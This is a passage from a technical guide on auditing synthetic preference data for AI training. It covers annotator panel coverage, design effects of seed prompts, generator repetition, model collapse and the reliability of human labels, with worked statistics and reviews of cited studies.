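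- 42% were born in the US or the UK. Nine people were born in India and four in China.
- 65% described themselves as white, and 59% had a university degree.
- 51% were non-religious, and 31 people (2%) were Muslim.
- Of the 118 people born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, because every eligible African worker on the platform lived there.

All participants also spoke English and did paid tasks online. The researchers acknowledge these limits. The African figure is the most useful for an auditor because it shows that a region can appear in a summary table when the sample covers only one of its countries. Participants' ratings were also not perfectly consistent, but this is a measurement problem that better recruitment would not fix.

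To see whether such gaps matter, the researchers had random groups of participants pick the model they rated highest on average, then checked how well that choice suited other people. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole sample less well than those picked by groups of 100 people drawn from all of it. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that suited the whole sample slightly better but non-white participants worse, so an average across everyone can hide the harm to the group left out.

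In the invented file, a model judge gave every label, but the people frame still matters because the auditor must recruit a panel to estimate the 52% and the 42%. If the panel left out 15% of future users, and those users would choose the balanced answer 12 points less often than everyone else, both estimates would be 1.8 points too high. The estimated coverage bias would still be +2, since the shift cancels in the difference, but the auditor would estimate the true 50% as 51.8%.

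### Simulated people as a substitute

It would be cheaper to fill the gaps in a panel with simulated people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, introduced a measure of how well this works, the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's complete set of answers to a questionnaire as a point. For every real person they find the nearest simulated one, with distance defined as the average difference across the questions. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which describes poorly covered people without depending on the single worst case, and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours:

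respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(real person to nearest simulated person) / d₉₅(real person to nearest other real person)

A value of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be. Higher values mean that some real people have nobody like them in the simulation.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on 100 questions from each of two US surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. In each comparison, they used a group of 100 real people and a group of 100 simulated people with the same demographic attributes.

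| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that keeps the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Every answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Drawing every answer independently produces people with incoherent views, such as someone who calls religion very important but never prays. This crude method still covered the real respondents better than any of the models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical methods to the same people they were trying to cover, while the models had only demographic attributes and a few of those people's earlier answers. But correcting the models' answers to match the real percentages on every question did not close the gap, and neither did simulating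 more people. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones on the World Values Survey, the three models tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13.

The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B produced people who resembled typical respondents but missed unusual ones. On the election study, GPT-5.4-nano produced combinations of answers unlike any real respondent's. Suchecki and Florès found a narrowing like Llama's in their European profiles. Real people's answers to 15 attitude questions varied in nearly ten independent ways, while the simulated answers varied in about five.

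The gap is a ratio of distances and does not convert into points of bias on a particular question, so a simulated panel with a poor score could still get one average right. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) report more favourable results in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, where four models answered questions about AI in place of respondents to a 2024 European survey. Some of the models largely preserved the order of age and education groups on broad attitudes, even when the levels were wrong. An auditor could reasonably use simulated people to guess which groups differ most and recruit those first, but the 42% itself should come from real people.

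### Which values the candidate answers express

Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the generator almost never writes the religious reply, the dataset will contain few if any comparisons that reveal the first group's preference, no matter who labels it.

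An obvious first step is to count the values in a dataset. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Value Imprint*. They drew up seven categories of value from the philosophical literature, and five researchers labelled 6,501 records from HH-RLHF by hand. They trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of three datasets: HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4. "Wisdom and knowledge" was the largest category in all three, ranging from 34% of HH-RLHF to 78% of WebGPT. "Justice and human and animal rights" was the smallest, at 1.76% of HH-RLHF, 0.17% of the Alpaca set and 0.04% of WebGPT.

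These figures are weaker evidence of missing values than they seem. Several categories describe what the user wants more than what the answer values. For instance, the classifier put a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel under wisdom and knowledge. It also read at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) of each record, starting with the user's words, so it would often have cut off much of the answer. That may be why the chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, which share the same prompts, had almost identical profiles, with 33.84% and 33.71% in the largest category. In a check of 500 results, the classifier was right 84% of the time, which is not accurate enough to support a share as small as 0.04%. Obi and colleagues also had no target to compare with, so they could show that justice is rare in the data but not that it is rarer than it should be.

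Zhang and colleagues made the missing comparison by surveying people. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and prepared three answers to each: a balanced one and two that leaned toward opposite values. Most sets of answers varied along one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious to secular values, the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. About 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each saw 20 prompts and chose among the three prepared answers and a standard one from Llama. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place their answers on the two scales.

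In all five countries, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side, and only 41% of people had scores in the range the models reached. That figure probably overstates the mismatch somewhat, because a participant who clicked at random would score near the middle of both scales and might be counted as outside the models' range. Sets of candidate answers give more direct evidence. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer.

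Using more models did not help much. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, and had a judge pick the answer in each set that better expressed a given value. Models fine-tuned on those choices barely moved toward that value. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Traditional answers appeared in 60% of these sets and survival answers in 53%, and models fine-tuned on answers picked from them beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But both methods used that judge, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

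They wrote the candidates for Community Alignment this way. This public dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor can see where people disagree. PRISM and HH-RLHF have only one annotator per prompt.

In the invented file, every contested pair sets a balanced answer against a one-sided one, but the one-sided answers may all lean the same way. If every one-sided answer on inheritance tax argues for keeping it, nobody can choose an answer that argues for abolition, and some people may choose the balanced answer only because it is closer to their view. The auditor should record the position of every candidate answer and list the prompts on which a major position never appears. This gap does not contribute to the +2 points, because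 the 50% target is defined on the existing pairs. Fixing it requires new answers, and people would have to judge the new pairs before anyone could know their target share.

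## Checking how much independent information the generated sample holds

The 6,000 contested pairs in the invented file came from only 120 seed prompts. The generator turned one seed about inheritance tax into 50 prompts, such as whether the tax punishes thrift and whether farms should be exempt, and then wrote a pair of answers to each. Because these pairs have a lot in common, a judge that chose the balanced answer in the first ten will probably do so in the eleventh, so the eleventh label adds little new information.

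Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview 50 people in each of 120 villages to save on travel. Neighbours tend to think alike, so these 6,000 interviews provide less independent information than 6,000 scattered across the country. The design effect measures the size of this loss.

### The design effect

Score each pair 1 if the judge chose the balanced answer and 0 if it did not. If p is the share of 1s, the variance of a single score is σ² = p(1 − p). Let m be the number of pairs per seed and ρ the correlation between the scores of two pairs from the same seed (unrelated to the ρ in Meng's formula). The variance of one seed's total contains σ² once for each of its m pairs, and ρσ² once for each of the m(m − 1) ways of taking two different pairs in order:

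variance of one seed's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With k seeds drawn independently, the variance of the grand total is k times as large. Dividing by n², where n = km is the number of pairs, gives the variance of the share:

variance of the share = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual formula for independent draws, and the bracket is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. This equals n when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, the 50 pairs from a seed provide only as much information as one pair.

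Suppose ρ is 0.15 in the invented file. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.15 = 8.35, and the effective sample size is 6,000/8.35, or about 719. The standard error (the typical chance error) of the 62% is therefore √(0.62 × 0.38/719), or 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 from the formula for independent draws. The share would typically move by roughly 1.8 points if the developer drew another 120 seeds and ran the same pipeline.

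Chance still cannot explain the 12-point gap, which is more than six standard errors wide. The design effect matters more for comparisons within the file. If the balanced answer won 6 points more often on taxation (45 seeds) than on immigration (30 seeds), the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors after accounting for the design effect, which chance could easily produce. Treating the pairs as independent would put the difference at 3.7 standard errors and make it look decisive.

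### Measuring it in a real file

An auditor who knows which seed each pair came from can estimate the design effect directly from how much the share of balanced choices varies between seeds. With 50 pairs per seed, the standard deviation of that share would be 6.9 points by chance alone if the pairs were independent, and 19.8 points if ρ were 0.15. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two, (19.8/6.9)², apart from rounding.

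Many pipelines make this harder because the groups of examples that share a seed overlap. Alpaca's script put three of its 175 seeds into every request, so each seed contributed to about 890 examples. In such cases, it is safer to run the pipeline several times with separate sets of seeds and compare the resulting shares.

The correlation also depends on what the auditor is measuring. Fifty answers about inheritance tax might be very similar in tone but vary widely in length, so the same file would have a large design effect for tone and a small one for length.

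### Large samples that were badly wrong

The design effect corrects only for chance error, which can matter little when a sample is biased, as two very large American surveys showed in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

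| Survey | Responses per round | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. It recruited people from postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. The Household Pulse's margins of error already allowed for design effects between 4.4 and 4.8, but the official figure still fell outside them in almost every round. Weighting the results for education and race did not remove the error either.

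Meng's formula shows how this can happen. The error is the correlation between people's answers and their inclusion in the dataset (the data defect correlation), multiplied by √((N − n)/n) and by the standard deviation of the answers. With 255 million adults (N) and 250,000 responses (n), the square root is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.5, so a correlation of about 0.01 can produce an error of 17 points.

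Bradley and colleagues also converted each error into a bias-adjusted effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error. For Delphi-Facebook in April 2021, it was less than 10. For the invented file, dividing the variance of a single human choice (0.25) by the squared error (0.12²) gives about 17. The file's 62% is about as good an estimate of what the target population would choose as asking 17 random people about one random pair each.

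The vaccine surveys also show that when estimated levels are wrong, differences between groups can be unreliable. In March 2021, the rank correlation between the official ordering of the states and the surveys' ordering was only 0.31 for Delphi-Facebook and 0.26 for the Household Pulse. By May, the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74. A difference between two topics in a synthetic file could be wrong in the same way.

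### When Meng's formula applies to generated data

The formula applies wherever the developer selects from an existing pool, but it cannot handle a generator's unlimited output. Bradley and colleagues treat a survey as a series of selections, where N at each stage is the number of cases remaining after the previous stage. A synthetic pipeline can be divided the same way, though this is an inference.

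Suppose the developer picks 6,000 prompts from a log of one million, and prompts on which people prefer the balanced answer are slightly more likely to be picked, with a correlation of 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √(994,000/6,000) × 0.5, or 3.2 points. If the generator instead writes 10,000 pairs and a filter keeps 6,000 with the same correlation, the error is only 0.2 points, because the filter discards a much smaller fraction of its pool. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first at the steps that keep a tiny fraction of a large pool.

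If the labels are also wrong, the calculated correlation includes their error, so it becomes a general index of data quality rather than a measure of selection alone. The bias-adjusted effective sample size remains valid.

### How much generators repeat themselves

Even with a new seed for every pair, a generator might repeat the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, most of them adapted from WildChat. They converted each answer to a vector and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, two Qwen models wrote identical mottos when asked for one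 for a page about success and wealth.

Answers drawn at random from different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they have no subject in common. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after correcting for the shared subject, but the raw scores exaggerate it.

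Newer models have the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. They also had a model label what each metaphor about time compared it to, and a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. People may use rivers just as often, but there is no matched set of human answers to compare against. When Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting one, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

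For an audit, labelling ideas is more useful than measuring similarity. The auditor could list the main argument in each one-sided answer on inheritance tax and count how often each argument appears. A similarity of 0.8 can't be used as ρ in the design effect formula, because ρ describes whether the judge's choices agree, and similarity only describes wording and subject matter.

### Why models prefer typical answers

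Part of the cause may be the preference data that developers used to train the generator. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people have a "typicality bias", a tendency to prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a pretrained model assigned it a higher probability.

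Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the reward that training pursues as true quality plus α times the log-probability of the answer under the pretrained model. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. When several answers are equally good, the best solution under these assumptions is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which favours whatever was already common. Suppose a pretrained model generates arguments for keeping inheritance tax 60% of the time and for abolishing it 40% of the time, and people consider the two equally good. With γ at 3, the model would generate arguments for keeping it 77% of the time, since 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. Collecting more labels from people with the same habit would not remove the effect.

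The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the pretrained model used. They are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted them using the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

Both SFT and preference training can reduce the diversity of a model's output. On a poem-writing task, where diversity was measured as 100% minus the average similarity, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.4% after pretraining, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference training with DPO, so SFT accounted for most of the loss. But SFT doesn't have to reduce diversity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models vary more than their target, and fine-tuning can bring models closer to the target whether they vary too much or too little.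 More variety is therefore an improvement only if the target population varies that much.

### Whether varied data trains better models

Two experiments suggest that variety can help, though both concern mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. In the first, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write several sets of 1,000 maths questions, using a different kind of request for each set. A third model wrote the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on each set. The small models averaged 32.8% on three tests before fine-tuning. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions requested in lists of five raised it to 34.3%. The highest average, 37.5%, came from verbalized sampling, which asks over several turns for multiple answers and the probability of each.

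The second experiment shows that it matters whether a model is tested before or after reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained models by SFT and then by reinforcement learning. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SFT on non-repeated examples gave a score 5% lower than SFT on fewer examples repeated several times. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on non-repeated examples scored 5.94% higher. A plausible explanation is that repetition improves a model's usual answer but leaves it fewer alternatives to explore.

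In most of the experiments, one pass over unique data did worse than two passes over half as much data, even after reinforcement learning, so unique examples are not the better choice in general. It is safer not to judge a dataset by scores taken immediately after SFT. Whether a model solved a problem at least once in 64 attempts predicted its later ranking much better than its average score did.

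### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on the output of the last, rare content disappears and the output becomes less varied, a process called model collapse. Sampling alone can cause this. If 1% of answers express some minority position and the next model trains on 100 of them, the chance that none of the 100 expresses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Later generations then can't learn the position because it is no longer in their training data.

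Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on discarding the old data, and that the error stays bounded if developers add synthetic data to the original human data. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. A bounded error can also stop falling, and *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt the gains from adding more data.

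*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested accumulation on five small models. Over five rounds, each model generated new questions by the Self-Instruct method, and an outside model checked the answers. None of the models collapsed, and all five finished above their starting scores, but they scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than copies trained on the human data alone. An average can also hide losses. In a separate analysis of one Llama model, skills that were already strong improved, while algebra and scheduling, which were weak, got worse. When Luo and colleagues aimed new questions at each model's weaknesses and selected those on which its uncertainty was high, all five scored higher than the copies trained on human data.

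Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on documents it wrote does not always amplify its quirks. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), doing so strengthened a planted trait in only 12 of 270 trials.

The developer of the invented file trains once, on another model's output, so there is no loop yet. A loop would begin if the finished assistant generated the next dataset. The auditor should therefore record which model generated each batch and keep the human data separate.

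### Comparing the remedies

The table below compares some remedies using the formula for the design effect. In each row, the balanced answer wins 62% of the pairs.

| Version of the file | Pairs | Seeds | ρ | Effective size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 6,000 | 120 | 0.15 | 719 | 1.8 points |
| Ten times the pairs | 60,000 | 120 | 0.15 | 791 | 1.7 points |
| More varied prompts | 6,000 | 120 | 0.075 | 1,283 | 1.4 points |
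| Ten times the seeds | 6,000 | 1,200 | 0.15 | 3,750 | 0.8 points |

Generating more pairs from the same seeds adds almost no independent information, because the effective size cannot exceed the number of seeds divided by ρ, which is 800 here. Removing near-duplicates helps only if it also lowers ρ. Adding seeds is the best way to increase the effective size, and drawing them from a log of real requests can also reduce coverage error. If the same few people write all the new seeds, the seeds will resemble each other and the gain will be smaller than the table shows.

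Changing the prompt takes little effort, but its benefits are less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changes to prompts and sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

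Better evidence supports asking for several answers at once, which also produced more varied values in the experiments behind Community Alignment. The probabilities that verbalized sampling also requests may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers and let GPT-4o give up to 100. A plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of them, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

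Using several generators protects against one model's peculiar habits but does little about habits the models share. The similarities between models that Jiang and colleagues measured suggest there are many of these. Before paying for a second generator, an auditor can have it answer a few hundred of the existing prompts and check whether it produces arguments the first one missed.

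## Checking what human annotators' labels measure

In the coverage estimate, a panel of people supplied the 52% for covered topics and the 42% for missing ones. The auditor will also need human labels to check the model judge. Any error in these labels affects every figure compared with them, so the labels need an audit too.

### How people answer, and the shortcuts they take

Survey methodologists divide answering a question into four steps, and Eckman and colleagues use the same steps to explain errors in labelling. Suppose a panel member compares two answers about inheritance tax and must choose the one that would better help someone undecided:

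1. Comprehension: the panel member works out what the instruction means, including what counts as help.
2. Retrieval: they recall what they know about the tax, which they need in order to notice that one answer gets the threshold wrong.
3. Integration: they weigh that mistake against the answer's clearer structure and reach a judgement.
4. Mapping: they fit the judgement to the buttons on the screen, which may offer only "A" and "B".

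Doing this for hundreds of pairs is tiring, so people often satisfice, settling for an answer that is good enough. Eye-tracking studies have shown survey respondents skipping options in a list. Respondents also tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the term, as people do with "helpful" and "harmless". Eckman and colleagues point out that the labelling screen for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, put extra information about three of its questions behind links or pop-ups.

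A person may also take more extreme shortcuts, such as clicking the same position every time or giving a false answer to avoid follow-up questions. In a preference task, someone who has to explain every "much better" might start clicking "slightly better".

When a question asks for an opinion, people often form it on the spot, and whatever they have just seen can influence it. For example, a fairly partisan answer may seem balanced right after an extreme one. People also tend to accept a suggested label instead of judging for themselves, so an auditor should never show the panel the model judge's choice.

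### Screen layout and question order

Screen layout can change the labels annotators give. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet in each layout.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
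| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The shares of tweets labelled as hate speech and as offensive language each varied by about 7 percentage points, even though the tweets were the same throughout. The single screen gave the lowest share of each, as would be expected if people satisficed by ticking one box and moving on. Fatigue may explain why people who labelled offensive language second, after answering hate-speech questions about up to 50 tweets, flagged less of it than those who labelled it first.

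Beck and colleagues found a larger effect of question order in an earlier experiment, which Kern and colleagues summarise. People marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Splitting the questions across two screens lowered the share of tweets marked offensive in the earlier experiment, from 40.0% to about 35%, but raised it in the later one. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction for layout and has to test the layout the panel will use.

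Kern and colleagues also trained copies of BERT, a small language model widely used for classifying text, on the labels from each layout. Copies trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other four layouts. There was no such pattern for hate speech. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so the single-screen labels for offensive language were probably noisier, not just more lenient.

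### When the same person answers twice

An auditor needs groups of people to compare layouts, but can test one person's labels by asking the same questions again. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten people judged the same pairs of answers three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), too few to rule out random choice.

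In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers that seemed to vary at random. He called these responses non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference optimization with human labels. They argue for checking that the labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

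They looked for cases where one person had rated similar content twice, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent. Their other dataset came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. In that dataset, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

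Both percentages include cases that are not inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involved the same answer to the same prompt, and a person can consistently like one model's answer more than another's. PRISM's participants routinely rated several models' answers to one prompt, which probably also explains a much higher figure in the paper's appendix, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in substance. By the appendix's classification, the person gave the worse request the higher harm score in roughly 106 of the 240 cases.

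For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. That left 44, which they sorted into four types:

| Type | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
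| Measurement artifact | The person misread or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has real but unfinished views | A reply agreeing with a claim about insurrectionists, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

Each type calls for a different response. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the instrument or screen annotators to deal with artifacts. They would train on genuine preferences, even when they conflict between people.

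The counts are a weak guide to how common each type is. The researchers sorted the cases themselves, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They report that every inconsistency on generic content such as greetings was a non-attitude, but content type was one of their sorting criteria. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so they could not estimate how often non-attitudes occur overall. The most serious limit for an audit of contested questions is that only 4 of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political content. Three of those were constructed preferences and one was unsettled.

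### Reworded items and the 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. Each person's two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5.0% of comparisons for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

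One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that judgment is debatable for the reactor pair. One prompt asked how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", while the other asked for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, perhaps because maximising output sounds like an ordinary engineering goal. In a follow-up survey with reworded items, two of the 15 participants changed a score by at least 15 points. *PluriHarms* also covers only English prompts and annotators in the United States, and its participants rated prompts instead of answers.

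The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This calculation uses neither repeated nor reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random

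A ratio near 1 means that a rater's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65.

But a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean an annotator is confused. An annotator who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous will have more varied ratings on that theme than one who considers them all dangerous. Removing the first annotator would make the verdicts stricter but not more accurate.

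The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconstruct. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. Seventeen of PluriHarms' 150 prompts is 11.3%, and only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. A random half of the raters would probably reverse some borderline verdicts too, so the auditor would need that baseline to know how much of the change is due to inconsistency.

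One objection is that the raters were inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. This is convincing for the role-model question but less so for "Hello", where a bored person would behave the same way. Another objection is that existing statistical models of noise can handle the problem. Their reply is that a label with no preference behind it, a non-attitude, differs in kind from a weak preference. Training on someone's choice of A can be defensible if they would choose A in 75% of contexts, but a non-attitude contains no preference to recover.

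Errors that depend on wording or order do not average out over many labels. Repeating questions adds cost, but a small subset of repeats is enough to be useful. Nobody has shown how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. The case for testing labels is therefore much stronger than the case for removing raters.

### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

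Whether errors average out depends on their direction. Suppose a share p of people prefer the balanced answer, and each label has the same chance e of being wrong whichever answer the person prefers. The recorded share is then

recorded share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 70% prefer the balanced answer and 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Labeling errors multiply the share's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, so here the distance falls from 20 points to 12. Errors can move the share past 50% only if more than half of the labels are wrong.

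An error rate of 20% is realistic. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people who labeled the same pair twice gave the same label 68% of the time, although this comes from only ten people. If each person has a fixed preference and makes independent mistakes at rate e, their two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong. The chance of agreement is then (1 − e)² + e², which equals 68% when e is 20%.

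With five labels per question, the weaker preference would lead the majority to favour the wrong answer 28% of the time instead of 16%. The same noise would distort the coverage estimate by changing the panel's 52% and 42% to 51.2% and 45.2%. The difference between covered and missing topics would shrink from 10 points to 6, and the estimated bias from 2 points to 1.2. Dividing the observed difference by 1 − 2e restores the 10 points, but only if the mistakes are symmetric.

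Let a be the chance that a preference for the balanced answer is recorded as a preference for the one-sided answer, and b the chance of the opposite mistake:

recorded share = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Again suppose 70% prefer the balanced answer, but now a is 30% and b is zero. The recorded share is 49%, so the majority preference appears reversed. Only 21% of the labels are wrong, almost the same proportion as before.

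One-sided mistakes can also create a preference where there is none. If people are evenly split, a is zero, and b is 24%, then 12% of the labels are wrong and the recorded share is 62%. A real 70% preference with random noise can produce the same share.

Asking annotators the same question twice will not reliably separate these cases, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same label both times, as will everyone else who reads it that way. To find errors that consistently favor one kind of answer, the auditor has to look at what the chosen answers have in common.

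### What a dataset can measure, and what people chose

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for checking what annotators' labels measure without deciding in advance what to look for. They distinguish measurable preferences, the ways the two answers in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer people choose. A dataset can't measure preferences for answers it leaves out, such as a religious reply to a user struggling with a loss.

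The method has three steps. First, the researchers convert the two answers in each pair to vectors, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, on the differences. It describes each difference using about four features from a fixed list of 32. Second, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs to check whether it fits. Third, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. The first two steps don't use labels, so an auditor can run them before paying a panel of annotators.

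Across seven datasets, these features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. They also matched 60.4% of the reasons annotators wrote for their choices, compared with 33.3% for features randomly chosen from those absent from the pair. These results are correlations, so a feature may predict a choice without causing it.

In PRISM, participants were 9 points more likely to choose an answer with a neutral, non-partisan tone and 8 points less likely to choose one that asserted definite opinions. But they were 14 points less likely to choose an answer that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic. A panel might therefore like one balanced answer and dislike another that seems evasive.

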